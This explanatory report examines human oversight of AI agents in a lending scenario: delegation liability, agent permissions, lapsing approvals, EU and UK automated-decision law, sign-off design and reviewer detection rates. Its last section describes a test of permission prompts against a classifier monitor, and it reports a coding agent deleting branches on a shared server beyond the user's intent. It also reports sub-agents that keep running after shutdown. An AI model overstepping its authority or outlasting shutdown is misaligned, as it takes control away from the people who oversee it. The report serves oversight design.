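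Checking whether each agent followed its instructions would not reveal that an instruction had been changed before the agent received it. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026) demonstrated this in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, using a simulation of bank payments. They reversed a priority, such as putting the customer's convenience before the bank's, before it reached the software that carried it out. This changed how the software handled the payment in 4 of 32 distinct situations, but the software followed the instruction it had received every time. A reviewer could find the error only by comparing that instruction with the one the bank had authorised.

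Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which agents recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or to refer to a person. This would help, but it relies on the agent to notice the problem, and too many referrals would wear out the people who receive them. A fixed form is less ambitious and probably more dependable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends structured hand-offs between agents. The lender could require the income agent to list any missing months in a set field, and stop the file if any are listed. A similar field for marking matches as "confirmed" or "possible" would have kept the missing word in the refused applicant's file.

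### Liability along the chain

The income company's agent may call on a third company's agent to categorise payments, and the lender has no contract with that third company. Tomašev and colleagues say liability should then follow the contracts, so the lender holds the income company liable, and the income company seeks its money back from the third company. Checking works the same way. The income company checks the third company's work, and the lender checks both the income figure and the signed proof that the income company did its check.

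*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for trade between agents, says the question of which agent should be held responsible for a failed sub-task has "no canonical answer today". It would require a new signed obligation at each hand-off and a record of how well each agent worked and how well it chose the agents it delegated to. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would make a delegating agent liable for its sub-agent's violations and require the sub-agent to hold its own certificate for the task's level.

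*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) instead divides responsibility into shares. Each hand-off has a number α between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the decision the sender passes on. If the lender passes 0.8 of a decision to its agent, and that agent passes half of its part to the income agent, each agent ends up with a share of 0.4. The paper offers a proof that the agents' shares always add up to one, but here they add up to 0.8 because the formula leaves out the 0.2 the lender kept. That is easy to correct, but a person or company still has to answer for the agents' shares, because the agents cannot.

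The longer the chain, the less reasonable it is to expect the person at the start to check the far end. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for this, named after the gaps that foresters cut to stop a fire spreading. At set points in the chain, an agent must do one of two things:

- take on full liability for everything that happens further down, so that the user need not pursue anyone else
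- stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. In the plumber's case, the lender might place one where his bank statements leave its systems. The lending agent could go ahead if someone had agreed to take responsibility for whatever the outside agents did. Otherwise it would stop, and the officer would decide whether to let another company read the statements or add them up herself.

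An agent owns nothing, so if it takes on liability, a person or company has to back its promise to pay. The lender could do this and has the strongest reason to, because it chose the agent and already answers to the applicant. But the firebreak would then protect the officer more than it protects the lender.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making an AI agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its authority or fails to keep the required logs. The person or firm the agent acts for would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings, and the platform the agent connects to would be responsible for careless security. High-risk providers might also have to buy insurance or post a bond before operating. The proposal assigns responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. If an income figure were wrong, that would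 usually be the income company, provided the lending agent had given it the right task.

Insurance is available but limited. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re and several startups now sell separate AI policies with cover of $2 million to $50 million. A capped policy cannot fully back a promise to cover everything downstream. Disputes are also likely, because, as Insurance Business's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes, the business may blame the developer and the developer may say the business set the agent up wrongly.

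For now, having the agent stop and ask is the more credible choice for most lenders, because it needs no new insurance market and leaves the decision with someone who can answer for it. A lender could still let the agent continue where a solvent supplier has contractually accepted the risk and the possible loss is well below the supplier's cover. The common technical standards would not help much with either choice. Tomašev and colleagues found that the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, has no provision for liability, and that Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to one another, accepts a task as complete without further checks.

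### Identity and permissions

A firebreak works only if the lender knows which agent is acting and for whom. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and list all its agents in one catalogue. It should also record whether an agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular person.

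Reid and colleagues go further and want each identity linked to a named owner who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour. This suits the lender better because, under IMDA's rule, the lender could tie the income agent to the lending agent. Someone investigating a wrong figure might then have to trace one piece of software to another before finding a person.

IMDA's rules on authority are stricter. An agent should have the minimum permissions for its task, for a limited time or a single session, and should not be able to transfer them. As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent more access than she has herself. Under this rule, if the officer at the refused applicant's lender had no right to open credit bureau reports, an agent using only her authority could not have opened one either. The lender would have to either give her access, which would also let her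 check the summary, or record that the agent works under the authority of someone with wider access, such as the head of consumer lending.

The person's access sets an upper limit on the agent's. An officer may be allowed to open every file in her branch, but the agent assembling the plumber's file needs only his. The lending agent cannot transfer its permissions, so it has to obtain a new, narrower key for the income agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes restrictions such a key could carry, including an expiry time, conditions on its use, a maximum number of further hand-offs, and a requirement for several people to approve it. For example, the income agent's key might open twelve months of the plumber's statements until five o'clock and allow no further hand-offs.

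Some keys make it mathematically impossible for a later agent to remove these restrictions. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI model may have chosen the restrictions. Cryptography would stop the income agent from widening its access, but it would not show that the lending agent had asked for the right statements.

Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after someone stops the agent supervising them. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass down the chain and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. The lender should therefore test whether the supervisor's stop button also stops any agents that the lender's agent has called.

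Some companies already limit what AI agents can do. Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, uses several agents to read customers' tax and company documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and human reviewers validate the result. The drug company MSD restricts agents in its suppliers' software to that software by default.

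The rules for longer chains of delegation are much less settled. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth, an established standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf, can record such a chain but does not itself narrow the authority at each step. *Authorization Architectures* found that early proposals agree on recording the chain and narrowing permissions at every hand-off, but calls this a shared intuition among a few sources, not a settled consensus. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November, according to the conference notice for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

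### An approval that lapses

Good permissions can still leave an old approval attached to a new set of facts. Kurz and colleagues wrote an exact condition to prevent this. They designed it for payments, but it also fits the release of a loan. When an act needs a person's approval, human control H is satisfied only if

H = valid(z, t) ∧ bind(z, a, m, p, γ, s)

The sign ∧ means "and". The first condition is that the approval is still current, and the second is that the person approved exactly this act, under these rules and on this evidence.

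| Symbol | Meaning | In the plumber's file |
|---|---|---|
| z | The approval | The officer's signature at 10:00, which expires at 18:00 |
| t | The moment of the check | 16:00, just before the lender releases the money |
| a | The exact act | Lend this applicant £12,000 |
| m | The mandate, which sets who may do what and within which limits | Officers may approve loans of up to £15,000 |
| p | The policy | Lending policy, version 12 |
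| γ | The configuration of the AI system | The current agent, prompts and scoring model |
| s | The state of the decision, including its evidence | At signing, file version 7, with income of £3,400 a month |

At 14:00 the income company discovers that its agent counted transfers between the plumber's own accounts as income. It corrects his income to £2,600, which creates version 8 of the file. At 16:00 the officer's signature has not expired, so the first part of the condition is true, but the second part is false because she signed version 7. H is therefore false, and the lender holds the money. The officer must review the new figure, then sign again or refuse the loan. A larger loan, a new lending policy or an update to the scoring model would have the same effect.

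An approval is only one of the nine conditions in the full test:

A = I ∧ S ∧ P ∧ Z ∧ C ∧ H ∧ ¬R ∧ K ∧ W

The lender must have confirmed the identities of those involved (I), and the act must fall within their delegated powers (S) and follow policy (P). The evidence must support the act (Z), the AI system must have its approved configuration (C), and human control must be in place (H). The authority must not have been revoked (¬R, where ¬ means "not"). The institution must be able to cover possible losses (K) and record the outcome (W). If any condition fails, the act does not go ahead.

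The evidence condition would have helped the woman with the "possible" default. Kurz and colleagues require clarification, a hold or a referral when an important fact is unresolved, and they reserve refusal for verified adverse evidence. The officer's signature would not have been enough to refuse her over an unconfirmed match.

They also define when someone who only monitors the system counts as controlling it. She must have the power to stop it, enough information, and enough time. If she needs nine minutes to notice a problem, assess it and stop a payment, but the money leaves after six, her monitoring does not count as human control.

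In the simulation, the correct rule blocked 123 of 144 payment histories. A version that relied on an earlier check released 23 of those 123 payments, while two versions that checked the current state made no errors. The simulation shows how the fault arises, but not how often it would occur in a real bank, because the researchers constructed the cases. They also surveyed practitioners about a held payment but received only 15 responses. The approval model is still a proposal, and the simulation did not test whether a person would read the new evidence before signing again.

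A lender adopting it would have to decide which changes cancel an approval. If a corrected postcode does, officers will keep signing the same files again and may stop reading them. If only a new loan amount does, the income correction will go through without a new approval. The head of consumer lending should be responsible for that choice, since it determines what an officer's signature covers. Kurz and colleagues also want every held payment to have a responsible person, a deputy and a deadline. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone else and the payment stays on hold.

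## Where human sign-off must sit in the workflow

Even a current approval of the right version of the file can come too late for the approver to change anything. An organisation therefore has to choose its sign-off points, the steps where a decision or action cannot go ahead until a named person approves it. Data protection law partly determines these points when a decision seriously affects someone. Suppose the lender has customers in both the European Union and the United Kingdom, where the rules on automated decisions now differ.

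### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome.

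If an officer really decides each case before the applicant hears the result, Article 22 does not apply. If software decides, the lender must qualify for one of the exceptions, and in most cases it must afterwards give any applicant who asks access to someone with the power to change the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) gave lenders less reason to assume that an officer's signature is enough to show that a person decided. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued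 that its clients made the actual decisions.

The court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and it relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it would not have made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it generally did not know how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to determine whether German law authorised this kind of scoring.

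The lender in the invented case runs the vendor's model itself, so the ruling does not match its position exactly, but the reasoning largely applies. If officers refuse nearly everyone whose score is below the cut-off, without looking at anything else, the score has in effect decided the application before they sign. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority, quotes European guidelines that warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" in this way. Under the same guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account.

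A high rate of agreement does not prove that officers are rubber-stamping, because they should often agree with a good model. Better evidence of real review would be files in which an officer considered something besides the score, including some in which this changed the result.

The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no point for human sign-off. The software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and removed them permanently if the low ratings persisted, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the process. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said,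 "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

Uber has appealed. According to Reuters, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority also objected to the temporary suspensions, because drivers could not earn through Uber while suspended. If the fine survives the appeal, companies will find it hard to argue that an automatic measure needs no human review because it is temporary.

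### The UK test for meaningful involvement

On 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system based on safeguards, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the relevant chapter, *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation that makes a significant decision in this way must tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data.

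A UK lender does not always need an officer's signature before it refuses a loan. It can have an officer decide each application, or it can admit that software decides and provide the safeguards. The danger arises when software decides, an officer signs, and the lender treats the signature as a reason not to offer the safeguards.

The legislation does not define "meaningful", although ministers can define it by regulation if Parliament approves. In the meantime, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has set out five criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). These criteria create a difficulty for the officer who signed the first applicant's refusal.

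| What the reviewer should do or have | The officer who signed the refusal |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | She signed before the lender told the applicant |
| Be able to influence the outcome | She could reject the agent's recommendation |
| Have the discretion and authority to change the decision | She had both on paper |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Nobody had told her that the agent shortened credit records |
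| Take into account the relevant data and factors | She did not know that the default was only a "possible" match |

On the ICO's reading, the lender may have made a solely automated decision even though a trained employee signed it in good faith. If so, the applicant should have received the safeguards for such decisions.

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria in every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the lender's officers examine one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen applicants are subject to automated decisions. Sampling may still help find faults in the system. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

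The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. Typing in the data does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone applies for a loan. So neither the engineers who designed the summary nor the credit manager who set the cut-off can provide the human involvement in an individual refusal, however much they influenced it.

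Under the draft, a loan outcome based on a cut-off score is a decision by the system, even if the credit manager wrote the rule, because the software has to evaluate the applicant's personal information to produce the score. The ICO accepts that some software only carries out a human decision. A shop's till, for example, only applies the shop's decision about which payment cards to take.

The lender can plan around these five criteria, but their wording will probably change. The ICO (2026) consulted on them from 31 March to 29 May, and its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the older guidance available until the new text is ready. On 13 November the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

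The Spanish authority's (AEPD) test includes many of the same points and adds two that an employer could easily miss, independence and time. A reviewer may have the authority to disagree with the system and still avoid doing so because her employer has invested heavily in it or limits how many outputs staff may dispute. On time, the AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or about 21 pages a minute. A loan officer with a target of 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which may be enough for a clean file but not for one with a disputed default.

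### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR test depends on who made a particular decision, while the EU's AI Act mostly concerns whether people can control the system that helped make it. Article 14 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness.

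Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
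- stop it safely with a button or something similar.

Article 26(2) adds a requirement for the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*). A lender could therefore fall short even if the vendor supplied a working override function, for example by giving the job to a trainee who needs her manager's permission to use the override.

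Neither article requires a person to approve every loan. A supervisor who watches the agent live and can halt it might be enough for the AI Act, if the oversight suits the system's risks and autonomy. This would not satisfy the GDPR, because the supervisor takes no part in most individual decisions. A lender can therefore comply with one law without complying with the other.

The AI Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An introductory passage of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This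 is a large exception, because a false match by the police or at a border can do some of the worst damage.

None of these AI Act duties applies to the lender yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. The version of Article 14 on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same two dates for the oversight rules.

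The delay could last much longer for some systems. The law firm Orrick points out in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that a system on the EU market before the new date comes under these requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that buys its scoring model in 2026 and leaves it alone might never have to meet the Act's oversight standard for that model, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the lender.

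Regulators will also have to work out how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the lender has an override button and a training course, but she would need something closer to an experiment to find out whether officers notice a wrong default.

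### Choosing the points that the law leaves open

Most of an agent's steps, such as fetching records, reading statements and writing summaries, are not significant decisions about a person, and the laws on automated decisions mostly leave the organisation to choose which of them need approval. IMDA's framework suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for those that users want to approve themselves. For example, a delivery agent is behaving unusually if it picks a route twice as long as the median, and a user might require an agent to ask before spending more than a certain amount.

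Applied to the lender, these criteria would produce several sign-off points, most of them earlier or later than the officer's signature.

| Step | Reason for requiring approval | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| A record marked "possible" enters the file | Unusual evidence | Whether the record belongs to this applicant |
| The agent requests a type of record it has not used before | Unusual behaviour | Whether the task needs it |
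| The lender sends a refusal | High stakes | The full evidence, including what counts in the applicant's favour |
| The lender releases the money | Hard to undo | Whether the approval still covers the current file |
| The loan exceeds a branch manager's chosen limit | User-set limit | Whether the branch wants the extra risk |

The sign-off point in the first row would have helped the refused applicant most. Her lender put sign-off at the end of the process, after the agent had removed the word that the officer needed to see. A check when the uncertain record arrived would have interrupted only files with such a record, and the person checking would have had the bureau's report in front of her.

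An organisation should also look for steps where people can drop out of the process without a human decision. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, keeps human checkpoints at both shortlisting and final selection. The first checkpoint matters because candidates whom the software leaves off the shortlist never reach final selection. A lender would have the same problem if its agent closed incomplete applications by itself, because officers could review every refusal and still never see those applicants.

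Dayos, for example, divides IT requests into three tiers. For the 60% of tickets that need no engineer, the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for the next 30%, which includes jobs such as repairing a failed connection between two systems. People handle the remaining 10% without the agent, though Dayos says it will reconsider parts of this tier as safeguards improve.

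The first tier works without an engineer partly because the person affected by the action also confirms it. An employee knows at once whether her new password works, but a loan applicant cannot check a refusal in the same way because she cannot see the file. Dayos can also review only a sample of these tickets every two weeks because staff can reverse every action. A lender could do the same for the agent's internal filing but not for refusals, at least if it wanted to claim meaningful human involvement in them.

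CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, requires sign-off depending on the type of action. It can read files without approval. By default it needs approval to edit them, which lasts only for the current session. It also needs approval to run system commands, but the user can make that approval permanent for a project or command. Internet requests need approval too, and rules to allow, ask or deny govern the use of outside tools. Users can loosen the settings for a harmless prototype and tighten them for a project with access to customer data.

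These defaults are sensible because people who must approve every trivial step soon stop reading the requests. The permanent consents are the weak point, because a command that was safe in March may do something different in June. Tencent tries to deal with this by requiring new approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user approved the same pattern before. For instance, an engineer who had agreed to let the agent download documentation might have to approve a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. This protection depends on the software recognising that the new command is different.

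### Loosening review over time

An organisation can also begin with strict review and relax it as the system builds a track record. For example, a clinic might let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription before it takes effect for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they take effect up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

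Much of the safety here comes from the narrow list. A cream that does not help is usually a smaller problem than a wrongly refused mortgage, and the patient can stop using it. Review after the fact is therefore easier to defend here than in lending.

A run of cases without errors is limited evidence that a system is reliable, though. Suppose a physician who would spot every error finds none in the first 100 patients. A system with a true error rate of 3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty, so the result cannot rule out such a rate with much confidence. After 500 cases without errors, the corresponding rate is about 0.6%. The evidence is weaker if the physician misses some errors. For the lender, 100 loan files without errors would be little evidence of how the system handles unconfirmed defaults if only two of those files contained one. The lender would do better to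 relax review separately for each type of file and to restore full review whenever the vendor updates the model.

### A cost test for review

Where the law allows a choice, a simple calculation can help to show whether review is worth its cost. The following test is only an illustration, with invented figures. It compares reviewing every case with reviewing none, and review pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × r × G

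The left side is the loss that review prevents in an average case. The right side is the total loss from doing the review, including the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct decisions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI system's decision is wrong | 3% |
| d | Detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch | 60% or 10% |
| L | Loss avoided by catching a wrong decision | €5,000 |
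| c | Cost of reviewing one case | €8 |
| r | Chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision | 1% |
| G | Cost of overturning a correct decision | €1,000 |

With these figures, the right side is €8 + 0.97 × 0.01 × €1,000, or €17.70 per case. More than half of that comes from reviewers' own mistakes, which an organisation could easily forget to count. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they save 0.03 × 0.6 × €5,000, or €90 per case, so review is worthwhile. If they catch only 10%, they save €15 and the lender loses €2.70 per case. Review breaks even when reviewers catch about 12% of the errors.

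The result depends heavily on d, which is probably the figure the lender knows least about. It can get the cost of officers from its payroll, but it has to measure how many errors they catch. A lender that cuts the time per file to save money may therefore make review worthless without noticing. Suppose a careful review costs €20 and catches 60% of errors, while a hurried one costs €8 and catches 10%. Once reviewers' mistakes are included, the careful review costs €29.70 per case and saves €90, a net gain of €60.30, while the hurried one loses money.

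The error rate also varies between files. If a file with an unresolved credit record has a 20% chance of a wrong decision, a review that catches only 10% of wrong decisions still saves €100 and costs €16. This is the financial argument for requiring sign-off when unusual evidence enters the file.

Choosing L is the hardest part, because it depends on whose losses the lender counts. The lender might lose only €400 in profit when it wrongly refuses a good customer. With that figure in place of €5,000, even a 60% detection rate saves only €7.20 per case, so the test fails. The applicant may lose a home or a business, but a lender that uses its own lost profit for L leaves out that loss and calculates only what review is worth to itself.

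Even if the test counted everyone's losses, it would not settle the matter, because it averages over people who each have legal rights. The refused applicant is entitled to contest a wrong decision about her even if the system is right about nearly everyone else. Human intervention also gives her benefits that the formula leaves out, such as the chance to explain that the default belongs to another woman with the same name. If a public body withdraws a benefit, the recipient may be entitled to a hearing regardless of how often hearings change the result.

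None of this justifies keeping a bad review. Officers who catch 10% of errors because they cannot see the credit report fail the cost test, and probably the ICO's test as well, for the same reason. When a right requires a review that costs more than it saves, the lender should give its officers more time and better evidence, then measure the detection rate again.

The UK's safeguards may cost the lender less, because it would need staff only for the applicants who object. But an applicant who does not know why the lender refused her has little to object to. The woman with the "possible" default might have assumed that her income was too low and applied elsewhere. If few people ask for a human review, the lender should check whether its refusal letters give applicants enough information to ask for one before concluding that the system works well.

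### What the approver sees and does

A sign-off point in the right place can still fail if the request for approval is poor. IMDA advises organisations to keep these requests short and clear, and to include details such as the action's risk or a confidence score. Long logs and raw data are hard to interpret. Tencent's agent, for example, explains a complicated command and its side effects in ordinary language before the user approves it.

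This advice is risky for the lender, whose engineers also wanted a short, clear summary. The request should therefore keep every mark of uncertainty from the source and link each adverse record to the original. The officer can then read one page for an ordinary file and open the bureau's report when she sees the word "possible". She should not rely on the agent's account of its reasoning instead of that report, since IMDA warns that such an account may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

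The reviewer's response should fit the action. A simple yes or no is enough when an agent wants to read a database. For a plan with several steps, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan before the agent begins. For high-risk actions, it says organisations can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects the action.

The lender should ask for reasons whether an officer agrees or disagrees with the agent. The recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study had to defend only disagreement with the AI system. If the lender requires a written paragraph only for disagreement, agreeing becomes the quickest option for a busy officer. An officer who wants to refuse an applicant should have to name the evidence she relied on, even if the agent also recommended refusal. She should also be able to send the file back for more information, so that she doesn't have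 to approve or refuse an unclear case.

The software that carries out the action should enforce the sign-off point. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, the open-source agent system, recommends such controls over instructions in an agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". At the lender, the loan system should refuse to issue a letter without a valid approval, whatever the agent sends it. Before launch, the lender can test this by telling the agent to send a refusal that nobody has approved.

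### When nobody responds

An agent will sometimes be unable to reach a human supervisor for approval, perhaps because the officer is ill or the approval system is down. IMDA recommends denying the agent's action by default in such cases. The same applies when an agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy.

In lending, "denied" must refer to the agent's action, not the loan. If the system treated an unanswered request as a refusal, the lender would be making a significant decision about the applicant with no human involvement. An automatic approval would also skip human review, and could leave her with a debt she cannot afford. The file should stay undecided, and the lender should send it to a deputy after a set time, much as Kurz and colleagues propose for held payments.

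Waiting can also harm applicants. The plumber may lose the van he wanted to buy if his application sits in a queue over a long weekend. The lender should therefore tell applicants when a decision is late and whom they can contact. It should also count expired requests, because a growing number probably means it has more sign-off points than its staff can handle.

Some actions cannot wait for a person to approve them. A bank that suspects fraud may have only seconds before the money leaves an account, and the Spanish authority recognises that an effect can arrive too quickly for a person to intervene. Blocking a payment for an hour is easier to undo than letting it go, so a bank has good reason to let software do it. Freezing the whole account is more serious. The ICO says a freeze can be a significant decision because of its effect on the customer's finances, and Uber's experience suggests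 that calling it temporary will not satisfy a regulator. A bank that automates freezes needs a legal basis, the accompanying safeguards, and someone on duty who can lift a mistaken freeze before the customer misses a payment such as rent.

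## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Human sign-off protects applicants only if the reviewer notices when the AI system is wrong. The detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, measures this directly. In several experiments, reviewers missed most errors, but the results depend heavily on the task, and in some settings people working with AI did clearly better than people alone.

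### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

Suppose a loan officer signs a refusal although the AI agent's summary shows two different dates of birth. She may have trusted the agent too much to look closely, or she may have been tired by her seventieth file of the day. Or, after a year of reading summaries, she may have forgotten that two dates of birth often mean two different people. The signed refusal would look the same in each case, but the lender would need a different remedy for each.

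Repeated review encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because trusting a mostly accurate system usually works. After 200 correct summaries, opening the credit report feels like a waste of time to a loan officer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. An officer who ignores the second date of birth makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she approves a loan without noticing a large debt that the agent failed to flag.

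Fatigue can affect even an officer who distrusts the agent. Attention declines over a long session and when there is rarely anything to find. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the second effect in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A more accurate system can therefore make its reviewers worse at spotting the errors that remain.

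Loss of skill takes longer. An officer who reads only summaries gets no practice in reading credit reports, so she becomes less able to check a summary against one. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

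A lender can tell the three causes apart by testing for each. It can measure automation bias by giving officers similar files with and without the agent's recommendation, and fatigue by comparing their decisions on early and late files. If officers are losing skill, their unaided work should get worse over months.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those requests for many customers with a classifier, an AI system that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for the change.

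Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. It never ran, whatever the tester chose.

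| | Human testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Caught when the other missed it | 6 | 800 |
| Detection early in a session | About 17% | No change with session length |
| Detection after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | No change with session length |

These figures imply that 110 commands got past both the testers and the classifier, and that adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

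The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

It is hard to know how closely the test resembles real work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer protecting her company's database. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones may be harder to spot. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of some code. The agent tried to delete copies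 on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. A tired reviewer could easily think the user had asked for this.

The classifier also does somewhat worse on real cases. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those actions were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people catch some dangerous actions, possibly including a few that the classifier would allow.

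Anthropic designed this comparison and published it to support a product change. It has a commercial interest in the results, because an agent that asks less often can work for longer. Its data from real use also favors the classifier. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and the users of each mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

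The lender should not assume that its officers catch 13.6% of errors, because reviewing a loan file takes minutes while answering a permission prompt takes seconds. But if the lender asked officers to approve each of the agent's steps separately, their job would be much like the testers'.

### When medical review with AI helps

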